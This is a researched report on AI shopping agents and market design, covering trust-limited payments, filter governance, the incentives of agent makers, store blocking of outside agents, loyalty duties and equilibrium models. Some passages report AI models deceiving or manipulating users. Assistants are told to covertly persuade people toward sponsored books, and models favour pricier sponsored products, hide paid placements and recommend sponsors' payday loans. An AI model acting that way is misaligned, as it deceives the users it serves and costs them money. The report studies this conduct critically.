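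Agents may weaken a protection that helped against spam, which is that many people wouldn't go to the trouble of paying in Bitcoin. An agent with a suitable wallet can pay in whatever way the seller asks. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that x402, a payment protocol for software, handled over 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026. Protocols of this kind can move money on blockchains, where no bank can reverse a transfer. If dishonest sellers lose their card accounts, they will probably start asking agents for such payments, and users will be protected only if their payment software refuses to pay sellers it has no reason to trust.

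### Limiting what an agent can lose to an unproven seller

AgentValve is a design for markets where anyone can register and payments are final. It is meant to limit how much dishonest sellers can take, even if they create thousands of false identities. Each agent extends trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of agents from the buyer to the seller together have enough unused trust to cover it.

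In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two honest agents each trust a dishonest one for 10 units. The dishonest agent creates four false identities that trust one another for 1,000 units each. Every payment from an honest agent to any of them must still use some of the original 20 units of trust, so the honest agents can lose at most 20 units in total, however much the false identities trust one another.

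While a payment awaits feedback, the system reserves the trust used to make it. If the buyer is satisfied, that trust becomes available again, and the buyer also trusts the seller directly for the amount of the purchase. If the buyer complains, the trust is permanently lost. If the buyer doesn't respond before a deadline, the trust becomes available again but doesn't grow.

A new seller can get started by paying a nonrefundable fee. In return, a trust root, one of a few agents the system treats as honest from the beginning, extends it the same amount of trust. Suppose a newcomer pays $150 to sell a $150 vacuum cleaner. If it takes the first customer's money and sends nothing, it has only recovered its fee. Doing this again under 100 new names would mean paying 100 more fees.

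The limit rises as the seller gains trust. After ten satisfied customers, buyers could trust the vacuum seller for another $1,500, and it could then take up to $1,650 in bad sales. As in the reputation model, the seller is tempted to exploit its good reputation, but here the loss has a known ceiling. That ceiling also depends on buyers noticing bad sales, because an agent that is happy with an overpriced or falsely described product will give good feedback and raise the seller's limit.

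Dishonest buyers can also do damage by paying honest sellers and then complaining. The design limits this damage by restricting the length of each chain. With a maximum of four links, every $10 that a dishonest buyer pays to honest agents can destroy at most $30 of trust between those agents. When Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the theoretical limit. In their tests, dishonest buyers did as much damage as the theory allowed, so the limit is a realistic estimate of the harm.

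They ran the system on a local copy of a blockchain, using a network built from real Ethereum transactions, so it hasn't yet been tested against sellers who stand to gain real money. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. That is trivial when buying a vacuum cleaner, but a lot for the agents on the Base blockchain described earlier, which had typically earned less than a dollar.

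This protection also burdens honest newcomers. The new vacuum seller would need ten sales at a profit of $15 each to recover its $150 fee, and it could sell only one machine at a time until its first customers gave good feedback. A trust root could let promising sellers in on easier terms, but the limit on losses holds only if the trust roots, which are chosen by the people who set up the system, are honest.

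## Who controls the filter, and who controls the buyer agent

Email users rely on their mailbox provider to decide which senders to trust, just as AgentValve's users rely on whoever chooses its trust roots. The provider doesn't explain its decisions to senders. Relying on the provider has worked well for most users, because it gains nothing when spam gets through. The maker of a buyer agent may have more of a conflict of interest, because sellers will pay for the agent's recommendations.

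### From public blocklists to private classifiers

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare spam filters with three other technologies that were meant to act for users: ad blockers, the recommender systems that choose what people see on large websites, and robo-advisors, which invest people's money automatically. They argue that email users' inboxes improved, but outsiders lost the means to challenge how the filtering worked.

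Volunteers maintained the best-known early blocklists, such as Spamhaus and SpamCop, and anyone who ran a mail server could subscribe. The criteria for listing an address were fairly open, and senders could apply for removal. Some lists covered whole ranges of addresses and so cut off entire regions or internet providers. Critics called this "digital redlining", but they could see what the lists covered, and they argued about it in technical forums and in court.

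When spammers moved to botnets in the mid-2000s, large providers came to rely on classifiers trained on the mail of all their customers. These classifiers coped better with changing spam, but they ran on private data, and senders whose messages disappeared got no explanation. Coordination between companies also became more formal. Administrators had once settled problems through mailing lists and direct contact, but the main forum is now M3AAWG, the anti-abuse industry group formerly called MAAWG. It restricts membership and keeps its proceedings private, so most senders don't help set the standards that determine whether their mail arrives.

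Gamba and colleagues conclude that outsiders can keep up an organised challenge only if they can judge the system's decisions from public information, run their own alternative on infrastructure the company doesn't control, and contest the rules through a formal procedure. Volunteers can still run mail servers and publish blocklists, but their lists are much less useful because volunteers can't see which messages millions of Gmail users have just reported.

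### Ad blockers and paid exemptions

Ad blockers are browser extensions that remove ads from web pages. Most relied on EasyList, a public list of rules that volunteers maintained and anyone could copy and change.

In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind the extension Adblock Plus, started a programme called Acceptable Ads, which let through advertisements that met its rules on size, placement, animation and labelling. Eyeo charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Publishers challenged ad blocking in German courts, which upheld both the blocking and the fees. By one estimate, Adblock Plus had about 100 million users by the late 2010s, so advertisers had good reason to pay.

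Acceptable Ads had some merit, because many websites depend on advertising and the programme rewarded less annoying advertisements. But Eyeo now earned money from the companies whose advertisements people had installed its software to avoid. Paid email delivery would have given mailbox providers a similar income. Users who disliked Eyeo's arrangement could switch to uBlock Origin, another ad blocker, which refused to join.

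Google later gained much more influence over what people could block. It co-founded an industry coalition that published standards for advertisements in 2017, and from 2019 its Chrome browser enforced them for every user. Google also changed how Chrome extensions work. An ad blocker could previously inspect each request a page made and decide whether to cancel it. Now it must give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google said this would improve security and speed, but it also sells more online advertising than anyone else. Firefox kept the old system, and uBlock Origin still works fully there.

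### Whether better filtering required central control

Large providers may instead have won in email because they filtered better. A provider that sees the mail of hundreds of millions of people can spot a new spam campaign early, and its advantage grows with its data. Volunteers also made mistakes. About 90% of EasyList's blocking rules did nothing in typical browsing, and a rule that wrongly blocked part of a page could stay in place for weeks or months.

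Gamba and colleagues accept that better classifiers explain part of the change, and say they can't tell from their cases whether inboxes could have improved without outsiders losing their influence. Their best evidence that central control isn't always necessary is that the ad blocker uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more kinds of advertisement than Chrome's built-in filter. This doesn't show that volunteers could have matched Gmail, because Chrome's filter was never meant to block most advertising. Advertisements are also easier to study than spam, since a volunteer can load a page and look at them, while spam sits in private inboxes.

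The history of email filtering shows that users can get a better service while outsiders lose influence over it, but not that one caused the other. Classifiers needed a great deal of private data, but they didn't require a closed industry forum or rule out appeals. Full explanations would have helped spammers, as Gmail's engineers recognised when they decided against sorting the spam folder by suspicion. An independent reviewer who could see a sender's record and correct mistakes would have revealed much less. To test for a causal link, researchers would need to compare providers with similar data but different rules for appeals.

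### Wanted mail that doesn't arrive

Small and independent senders bore much of the burden. Gamba and colleagues describe the barriers these senders face as significant and often opaque, but don't estimate how much wanted mail the providers block. That would be hard for outsiders to measure, because a sender usually can't tell whether a message went to the inbox or the spam folder, and many recipients never look in the spam folder. The provider knows where each message went, but learns of a mistake mainly when a user moves a message out of the spam folder.

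A filter's average error rate could be accurate and still not show that errors are concentrated on small or new domains. Suppose a provider diverts one wanted message in 1,000. Someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day would lose about seven a year and might never notice. But a choir that writes to 200 members could have every message diverted without visibly changing the provider's average. Large senders could at least learn what to do from the 2024 bulk-sender rules, whereas the choir's secretary may have no idea what is wrong.

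Small shops could have the same trouble with buyer agents. If an agent never shortlists a shop's vacuum cleaners, the shop sees only a lack of orders and can't tell whether its prices are too high, its pages are hard to read or the agent's maker distrusts it. Sharing records would help agent makers judge small sellers, but it may be difficult in Europe, where data protection law already restricts how email services share and keep information about senders' reputations.

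### How makers of buyer agents earn money

Google sells advertising, but it has never earned a commission on what spammers sell. Users also see the spam that gets through, and it annoys them. A buyer agent's maker may get money directly from the sellers the agent is supposed to judge, and users rarely see what the agent passed over. Whether this is a problem depends on how the maker charges.

| Source of income | What the maker gains from | Likely conflict with the user |
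|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Users who keep paying | It may save money by searching less |
| Same percentage commission from every seller | Any purchase, especially an expensive one | It may recommend buying too much or paying too much |
| Commissions that differ between sellers | Purchases from the sellers that pay most | It may recommend a worse product |
| Advertising | Attention to the advertiser's product | It may promote a product the user doesn't need |
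| Its own store | Profit on the store's goods | It may ignore better offers elsewhere |

Several large companies are already combining these roles. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, cite OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and Google's Universal Cart, a shopping hub announced in May 2026 whose agents can recommend products. They also report that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. Owens and Law, who work for an advocacy group, present this as a warning about steering. The difference could also arise because people with long shopping lists are more likely to use Sparky. Walmart could test this by offering the assistant to a random half of its customers.

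Owens and Law cite stronger evidence from researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton, who tested how AI models respond to advertising and company incentives. In most cases the models favoured a more expensive sponsored product over an identical alternative, even at double the price. They also failed to disclose paid placements and recommended payday loans from sponsors. These results show that current models will go along with such incentives, but not how often companies create them.

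A maker can promise that payments don't affect its agent's rankings, but users can't check. An auditor could, by giving the agent pairs of products that differ only in whether the seller pays the maker, much as Buecheler and colleagues changed one sentence at a time. The auditor would need access to the agent as ordinary users receive it, including any hidden instructions about sponsors.

### Whether people notice paid persuasion

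*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, April 2026) measured how well an AI assistant can steer people towards sponsored products. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real Kindle catalogue, and participants would receive the book they picked. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

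The last column of the table combines whether participants noticed any bias with whether they correctly identified the promoted books. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
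| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the assistant to persuade participants nearly tripled the share who picked one, compared with the search page. The five models were about equally persuasive. The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

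Only 22.3% of people in the ordinary persuasion group reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the assistant hid its aim. Hiding the aim made the assistant less persuasive, so a company would lose some sales by doing it. Even so, people using the assistant that hid its aim bought sponsored books almost twice as often as people using the search page.

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The assistant changed which book people chose without noticeably changing how likely they were to want it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, but most people who had kept theirs still did.

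The harm in this experiment was probably small. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average. In a real market, a seller with a large profit margin can pay more for a recommendation, and the margin may be large because the product is overpriced. The participants could also read the descriptions and choose for themselves. A user who lets an agent complete the purchase has even less chance to notice anything.

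If users don't notice steering, they won't leave because of it. A maker that cares only about profit gains from steering when

extra payment from the favoured seller > share of users who leave because of the steering × future profit from each user.

Suppose one vacuum seller pays the agent's maker a commission of $12 and a better one pays $4. If each user is worth $60 in future profit, steering users to the first seller is profitable unless more than about 13% of them leave. In the experiment, 14.6% of participants noticed bias when the assistant concealed its aim. If half of them left, the maker would gain $8 per user and lose about $4.40. A newspaper investigation could change that by making many users leave at once.

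Makers are therefore likely to protect users better against outright fraud, which leads to complaints and refunds, than against slightly worse products from sellers who pay. If that is wrong, audits of agents that earn varying commissions should show that they choose paying sellers' products no more often than equally good ones from sellers who don't pay.

### When a store's ranking and sellers' wording combine

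An agent's maker can be loyal to users and still leave them exposed if a store controls the order in which the agent sees products. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a store with six sellers and one shopping agent. The store decided how much its ranking depended on quality or on sellers' bids, which products got a badge, and whether to add a decoy, an option meant to make another look better. Sellers decided how much to bid and how aggressively to word their descriptions. They all learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating.

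The agent didn't learn. It gave each product a score of

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for position, badges, wording and decoys.

The first position added 1.30 to a product's score, and the second and third each added 0.90. Before bonuses, the best product, with a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, scored −0.012. The worst, with a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, scored −0.066. If the seller of the worst product bought first place, the product gained 1.30 but lost 0.35 for its "Sponsored" label. The agent would then be about two and a half times as likely to choose it as the best product in fourth place, assuming neither had a badge, a decoy or persuasive wording.

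Affonso measured the consumer's gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and averaged the results of 100 runs.

| Who adapts | Consumer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with ranking by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% higher |
| Store only | 0.222 | 27.0% lower |
| Both | 0.191 | 37.1% lower |

When both sides adapted, consumers lost more than twice the roughly 17% they would have lost if the two effects had just added up. When the store ranked by quality, persuasive wording did no harm, because good sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on wording. Once the store ranked by bids, poor sellers could buy the top positions, where persuasive wording also worked best. The worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

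Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It is "vertical" because a store and its sellers are at different levels of the market, and "tacit" because they never make an agreement. Competition authorities usually look for evidence that companies coordinated, and here they would find none. The arrangement is also more stable than price-fixing between rivals, who are tempted to undercut each other. A store has no similar reason to stop selling the top position.

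The size of the harm depends heavily on how little weight the simulated agent gives to quality. Replacing the worst quality with the best, at the same price, raises the odds that it chooses a product by only 11%. In ACES, an extra tenth of a star raised the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product by about 64%. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from both sides adapting together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. The simulated customers also had to buy one of the six products, so the store could not lose them by ranking badly, as a real store could. In a separate test, sellers' adaptation still helped consumers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when the store ignored quality altogether.

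The remedy, reducing the agent's position bias, is clearer than the size of the problem. In the simulation, position bias alone accounted for most of the harm, and with an unbiased agent the extra harm from joint adaptation almost vanished. An independent agent could reduce the bias by shuffling its shortlist, but a store that owns the agent may profit from leaving the bias in place. Asking users to check their agent's choices would help less, since simulated consumers still lost 15% when they overrode half of the agent's recommendations.

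### Stores that shut out other companies' agents

An independent agent is useful only if stores let it in. In an October 2025 letter to the AI search company Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, then sent them back without telling Amazon. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but that the courts suspended the order during the appeal.

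The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the main US anti-hacking law. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's machine. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet's assistant sends screenshots of a page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The servers never contact Amazon directly. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon, and it lifted the injunction.

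The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court limited it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. A court might rule differently on an agent that browses from its maker's own servers. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place despite a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

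Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

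Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the store's personalised pages. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon had also complained that customers struggled to return goods bought through accounts Perplexity managed. Perplexity replied in court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Both sides could be right, because a store can have real security concerns and also profit from keeping rivals out.

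These motives are hard to separate legally. Eric Goldman, who hosts the blog, points out in commenting on McCarthy's post that websites need the power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim more of it than they need. If stores enforce their terms against customers, customers could also face legal trouble for using an ordinary tool without reading every site's terms.

Blocking outside agents makes it harder for users to compare offers. Suppose Amazon sells a vacuum cleaner for $150 and another shop sells it for $165. An outside agent that Amazon blocks will report $165 as the best price. Amazon's own assistant will find the $150 offer, but Amazon has little reason to let it mention an equally quiet machine that costs $140 elsewhere. Blocking also discourages developers from having their agents prove who they are. Authentication helped honest email senders get their messages delivered,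 but a shopping agent that signs its requests is easier to block.

Stores and agent makers could instead settle access through shared technical standards, but users have little say in those. Gamba and colleagues examine the Model Context Protocol, which defines how AI agents connect to outside services. Anthropic released it in late 2024 and gave it to a new foundation about a year later. Anyone can propose changes, and the foundation publishes notes of technical meetings, so it is more open than M3AAWG. But a board of large members, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, controls the foundation's budget and membership rules, and consumer groups have no formal role. For now, stores' blocking of agents probably matters more to shoppers than these standards, because agents on Forter's network still place most of their orders through stores' ordinary web pages.

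### A legal duty of loyalty

Owens and Law want AI agents to have the same fiduciary duty as a human broker or lawyer, which means acting in the client's interest and avoiding conflicts of interest. An estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Under this duty, a software travel agent would have to find the cheapest flight that fits the user's needs, even if another airline paid its maker more.

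The main argument for a duty is that users can't protect themselves from steering they don't notice. Labels are a weak substitute, since in Salvi and colleagues' experiment more than half of the participants who saw them still chose a sponsored book. Competition between makers helps only when users can tell which agent serves them better.

One objection is that nobody can define loyal behaviour precisely enough for such complicated systems. Owens and Law answer that makers shouldn't release agents if they can't ensure the agents act in good faith. That goes too far if it covers honest mistakes. In Visa's test, agents failed nearly half of some shopping tasks, and an agent that buys the wrong laptop by accident isn't disloyal. A narrower rule could forbid makers from accepting payments that depend on which product the agent recommends. A maker could follow that rule without fully understanding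 its model, and a regulator could check compliance in the company's accounts.

Another objection is that sellers' money pays for free agents, and some users can't afford a subscription. But a free agent that steers a user into overpaying by $20 once a month costs that user $240 a year. A regulator could allow advertisements beside the agent's answers while forbidding payments for the recommendation itself, though Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that advertisers would value the recommendation much more.

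Robo-advisors already have to meet legal standards for serving their clients' interests, but such a duty can be hard to enforce. Gamba and colleagues cite audits from about 2018 to 2020 in which some questions about clients' attitudes to risk had no effect on the result, and firms that gave a client the same risk rating recommended quite different investments. Many platforms also earned money from their own funds, or by paying below-market interest on clients' spare cash. The US financial regulator proposed applying conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms themselves, but withdrew the plan in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

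Gamba and colleagues therefore want a duty that users can invoke, and they want outsiders to be able to inspect records of what each agent did. Auditors could use these records to check whether an agent looked at the cheaper vacuum cleaner before recommending the sponsored one. The records would also reveal a lot about the user, so auditors would need strict limits on what they could see and keep.

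Other proposals are meant to reduce the maker's power over its users. Bartholomew and Becher, in The Regulatory Review, suggest audited disclosures about how agents rank products and a right to move one's preferences and history to a competing agent. If switching were easier, more users would leave when they discovered steering, which would make it less profitable. Bartholomew and Becher would also have the rules expire after a set period unless lawmakers renew them, because the technology is changing quickly. Affonso suggests barring companies from running a marketplace, its ranking and a shopping agent at the same time. That would remove a serious conflict of interest, but customers would lose store assistants that some find useful.

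A duty of loyalty would do little about deceptive sellers, because a loyal agent can still believe a false claim.

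## Which market outcomes favour users

What users get from buyer agents depends on both how loyal the agents are and how sellers respond to them. A market may settle into one of at least four plausible equilibria, and some are much better for users than others.

### Four ways the market could settle

Suppose a quiet vacuum cleaner is worth $220 to a user and a noisy one $130. A small shop can sell the quiet machine for $150, and another shop sells the noisy one for $110. The user's gain is what the machine is worth to them minus its price.

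| Outcome | What the agent buys | User's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checks claims, which adds $5 to prices | Quiet machine, $155 | $65 |
| Agents ignore claims and pick the cheapest product | Noisy machine, $110 | $20 |
| Vetted sellers pay $15 per order for entry | Quiet machine, $165 | $55 |
| Sellers pay for the recommendation itself, and the noisy machine's seller wins with $15 per order | Noisy machine, $125 | $5 |
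| Agents buy only from approved large shops | Quiet machine, $170 | $50 |

In the best outcome for users, sellers' claims are informative because false ones are often caught and heavily penalised. A seller with a better product can then win by describing it accurately. The counterpart in email is authenticated mail from a domain with a good reputation, which the sender would lose by sending spam. Users and honest sellers both gain, including small sellers if checks are cheap. Shahidi and colleagues also expect producers to have more reason to improve their products when agents reliably send customers to the better ones. But once nearly every claim is true, checking starts to look like a waste of money, and if it stops, lying becomes profitable again. Returns and complaints are a more reliable check than inspections because they continue without anyone deciding to pay for them.

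If checks are too rare, agents may instead ignore claims and choose by price or position, much as they fell back on list order in the worst tool markets. This outcome can last even though it is bad for most people, because a seller that pays for an independent noise test gains nothing while agents ignore the result, and an agent gains nothing by reading claims that anyone could have made. In email, innocent words similarly lost their value as evidence once spammers overused them. Sellers with low costs benefit, as does whoever controls the order of the page, but users do well only when the products are nearly identical. A large agent maker could change this by announcing that it will favour tested products, much as Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition of delivery.

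Sellers might also pay for access to agents, as senders paid Goodmail for delivery and advertisers paid to get past Adblock Plus. A fee has some merit. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posts and add costs to online selling, because free posting invites floods of worthless content and fake listings. Paid access can last if a few agents reach most shoppers, since each seller then fears losing sales to a rival that pays. Agent makers and high-margin sellers gain most. Users may get a free agent, but they do much worse if sellers can pay for recommendations as well as access.

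Finally, agents could deal only with large sellers that their makers have approved. The arrangement sustains itself, because an unapproved shop can't build a record with agents that never buy from it, and the maker avoids most fraud with little effort. Small email senders had similar trouble building a record because large mailbox providers preferred established senders. Approved sellers gain, while users get reliable service but less choice and probably higher prices. Shahidi and colleagues contrast such "walled gardens" with open systems that verify identity. An open system would let a small shop prove who it is without a marketplace's permission, though the system would need wide adoption.

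The ranking in the table depends on the cost of checking. If checks added more than $15 to the price, users would do better with vetted sellers that pay for entry. A noise test costs about the same however many machines the maker sells, so a $10,000 test adds $1 to the price of each machine if the maker sells 10,000, but $100 if it sells 100. The market may therefore reach different equilibria for different kinds of claims. An agent's maker can cheaply compare promised delivery dates with actual ones, but it may take years to find out how long a motor lasts.

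### When lying stops paying

The earlier rule for deposits extends to any loss that a dishonest seller suffers when caught. The figures here are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose a seller gains *g* from a sale won by a false claim. Someone catches the lie with probability *p*, and the seller then loses *L*. Lying stops paying when

*p* × *L* ≥ *g*.

In the price-equivalent audit, GPT-4o accepted a price about $17 higher for headphones with a best-seller claim. If a seller invents that claim, *g* is $17. The loss from being caught then has to reach $170 if one lie in ten is discovered, or $34 if half are. The seller in the earlier example makes $60 by passing off a noisy vacuum cleaner as quiet, so its loss has to reach $600 or $120 at the same discovery rates.

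The loss can include a refund, a fine, a forfeited deposit and the profit from future sales. A shop that expects $5,000 of future profit from agents, and would lose all of it if caught, has no reason to lie for $17 if the chance of discovery is at least one in 290. Deterring a newcomer with only $100 to lose takes a chance of at least 17%, and a seller that can cheaply return under a new name has even less to lose. The same few checks therefore deter large sellers much better than small ones, which pushes agents towards the approved-sellers outcome.

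Heavy penalties can make up for weak detection, but honest sellers pay when they are wrongly accused. If the checker wrongly accuses them in 2% of sales, a $170 penalty costs them an average of $3.40 per sale, while a $34 penalty costs them 68 cents. Users and honest sellers are better off with more accurate detection and a smaller penalty, provided that this combination also deters lying and the extra detection doesn't cost more than it saves.

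The calculation also treats each sale separately. If a false claim stays in a listing for 200 sales, the seller earns $3,400 from it, so one $170 penalty at the end would not be a deterrent. Deterring the seller requires either a penalty that grows with the number of sales or an early check.

### Prices when an agent judges quality correctly

Even if claims are fully informative and every agent picks the best product for its user, prices can rise. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. An online store sells two of them, and a seller elsewhere offers the third. Without AI, shoppers compare only the store's two products and give too little weight to either price or quality, whichever stands out less. An agent considers all three products and picks the one with the highest value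 of

*θ* × quality − price,

where *θ* is the amount its user would pay for each unit of quality. The user then approves the purchase or declines it. Each seller sets a single price for everyone, knowing how shoppers or their agents will choose.

Without AI, price stands out in this market, so shoppers undervalue quality. They see the better product as less special than it is, and both sellers have to keep their prices down. The AI agent corrects this mistake, which allows prices to rise. It also brings in a third product, which pushes prices down, and either effect can be larger.

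To apply the model's formulas, suppose the store sells A and B, and the keenest shopper would pay $1,000 for A, $700 for B and $400 for C. Other shoppers value all three proportionally less, with valuations spread evenly down to zero.

| Who chooses | Price of A | Price of B | Average shopper's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who count quality at 70% of its value | $127 | $45 | $383 |
| Shoppers who count quality in full | $182 | $64 | $344 |
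| Agents | $173 | $47 | $355 |

If agents replace shoppers who undervalued quality, the price of A rises 36% and the average shopper is $28 worse off, even though each agent still makes the best choice available at the new prices. If agents replace shoppers who already fully valued quality, both prices fall and the average shopper gains $11.

When the store sells A and B, agents help consumers overall only if C is close enough to B in quality to be a serious rival. When the store sells A and C, agents help if the newcomer, B, is good enough. If both of the store's prices fall, no user of an agent is worse off than before.

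Letting users make the final choice isn't always safer. Guo and colleagues also model an assistant that shows each user the two best products and lets the user choose. Some users are worse off even though their best option, A, is on the list and has become cheaper. They bought A when the alternative was C, but A's price looks too high next to B. They switch to B and lose more in quality than they save. Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox" because the assistant ranks the products correctly but the user still makes a worse purchase.

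In the model, the agent knows each product's quality and each user's tastes perfectly. Sellers compete only on price, so none of the persuasion in the earlier experiments can happen. Real agents fall far short of this, as their mistakes in ACES showed.

The price increase also depends on shoppers having been too sensitive to price. In markets where companies profit from other kinds of mistake, agents should help more. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of phone contracts, where many people choose a plan that doesn't suit their usage. They also warn against expecting agents to make prices uniform, because many economists wrongly expected the internet to do that.

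### Sellers who complicate their fees

Shahidi and colleagues expect some companies to respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to work out. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, tested this with two sellers of an invented subscription service. The total payment was

set-up charge + months × (base fee + markup + charge for extra usage − credit).

Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units and one of three ways to present its fees: stating them plainly, putting the clauses in a different order, or quoting annual and bulk amounts that the buyer had to convert. The presentation never changed what the customer owed. The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Ning compared two ways of helping it. In one, the model wrote out the sums for a calculator, and ordinary software compared the results. In the other, the model received the correct totals but made the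 choice itself.

| Result over 48 contract scenarios | Calculator | Correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice made, with all seller strategies equally common | 84% | 69% |
| Consumer's average gain, with all seller strategies equally common | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Consumer's gain in the worst equilibrium | 32.9 | 53.1 |

The calculator did better than correct totals on a fixed set of offers, but worse once sellers could respond. To work out how sellers would respond, Ning calculated each seller's profit for all 81 combinations of strategies and looked for combinations in which neither seller would want to change its strategy. The last row shows the one that was worst for consumers.

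The mistakes the model still made with a calculator made confusing contracts profitable. In one case it left out some charges and calculated totals of 129 and 162 for contracts that cost 166.8 and 288. It then chose the contract worth 60 to the user after payment instead of the one worth 121.2. When both sellers used a markup of 4 and one reordered its clauses, the other earned 28.2 if it also reordered its clauses and 17.7 if it stated them plainly. In the equilibrium Ning fitted to 32 of the scenarios, both sellers used a markup of 4 and reordered their clauses. When the buyer had correct totals, neither added a markup.

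Consumers gained 20.1 more with correct totals than with the calculator, but sellers earned 14.5 less. Most of the consumers' gain therefore came out of sellers' earnings, and the overall gain was only about 5.6.

Longer reasoning was not a substitute for this help. On 12 of the scenarios, Ning let the model reason for up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) without either form of help. It chose correctly 87% of the time, but in the worst equilibrium consumers lost 4.3 on average and would have been better off buying nothing. When the model had correct totals, consumers gained 32.9 on the same scenarios.

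The size of the advantage is uncertain. When Ning redrew the set of 48 scenarios many times and recalculated the equilibria, correct totals ranged from 13 worse to 34 better than the calculator. The result was more certain when Ning kept the sellers' strategies fixed and tested them on 16 new scenarios. Correct totals were then 25.5 better, with a likely range of 10.7 to 42.1. The experiment also supplied the totals free and without errors, whereas in practice someone has to produce them.

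The result may apply mainly to weak agents. Ning proves that if a buyer always calculates payments exactly and picks the best offer, a seller gains nothing from complicated fees and will avoid them if they cost anything to write. The leading models of late 2026 probably come much closer to that exactness than Qwen3-8B does. Cheap agents may not, so a store could help their users most by publishing a verified total cost for each user's expected usage.

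### When rivalry between agents protects the user

A user may not need a loyal agent if several disloyal ones compete. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can take advice from AI systems with aims of their own. In the version of their model closest to choosing a shopping agent, each provider first fixes how its system will behave. The user then works out which system would serve her best and uses only that one.

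The result depends on a condition called market alignment. Suppose some weighted average of the advisers' aims, adjusted by a constant, is always within *ε* of the user's own aims. Then in every equilibrium,

user's benefit ≥ benefit from a perfectly loyal adviser − 2*ε*.

To see why, suppose the user were doing worse than this. Any adviser could then win her over by behaving exactly as a loyal one would. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to that behaviour, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their aims. Because that average stays within *ε* of the user's aims, the switch can't improve the user's position by more than 2*ε*. This holds even if nobody knows the weights.

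Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective combines good treatment for the patient with a bias towards its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company sponsors a system, these biases cancel out.

The same reasoning applies when three agents help a user buy a vacuum cleaner. Suppose each agent wants the best for her but also earns $12 if she buys its own sponsor's machine. If the three sponsors make all the machines on sale, the agents earn an average of $4 whichever one she buys, so *ε* is zero and competition fully protects her. Now suppose a small company that sponsors no agent sells a fourth machine. The agents still earn an average of $4 if she buys one of the other three, but they earn nothing if she buys the fourth. A constant of $2 is within $2 of both averages, so *ε* is $2, and the user could lose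 up to $4 when the small company's machine is the best choice.

Competition between agents protects users better against favouritism than against overspending, because biases that all the agents share don't cancel out. If every agent earns a 10% commission, they all gain when the user spends more. For machines priced from $100 to $300, the commission ranges from $10 to $30, so *ε* is $10 and the user could lose up to $20 however many agents compete.

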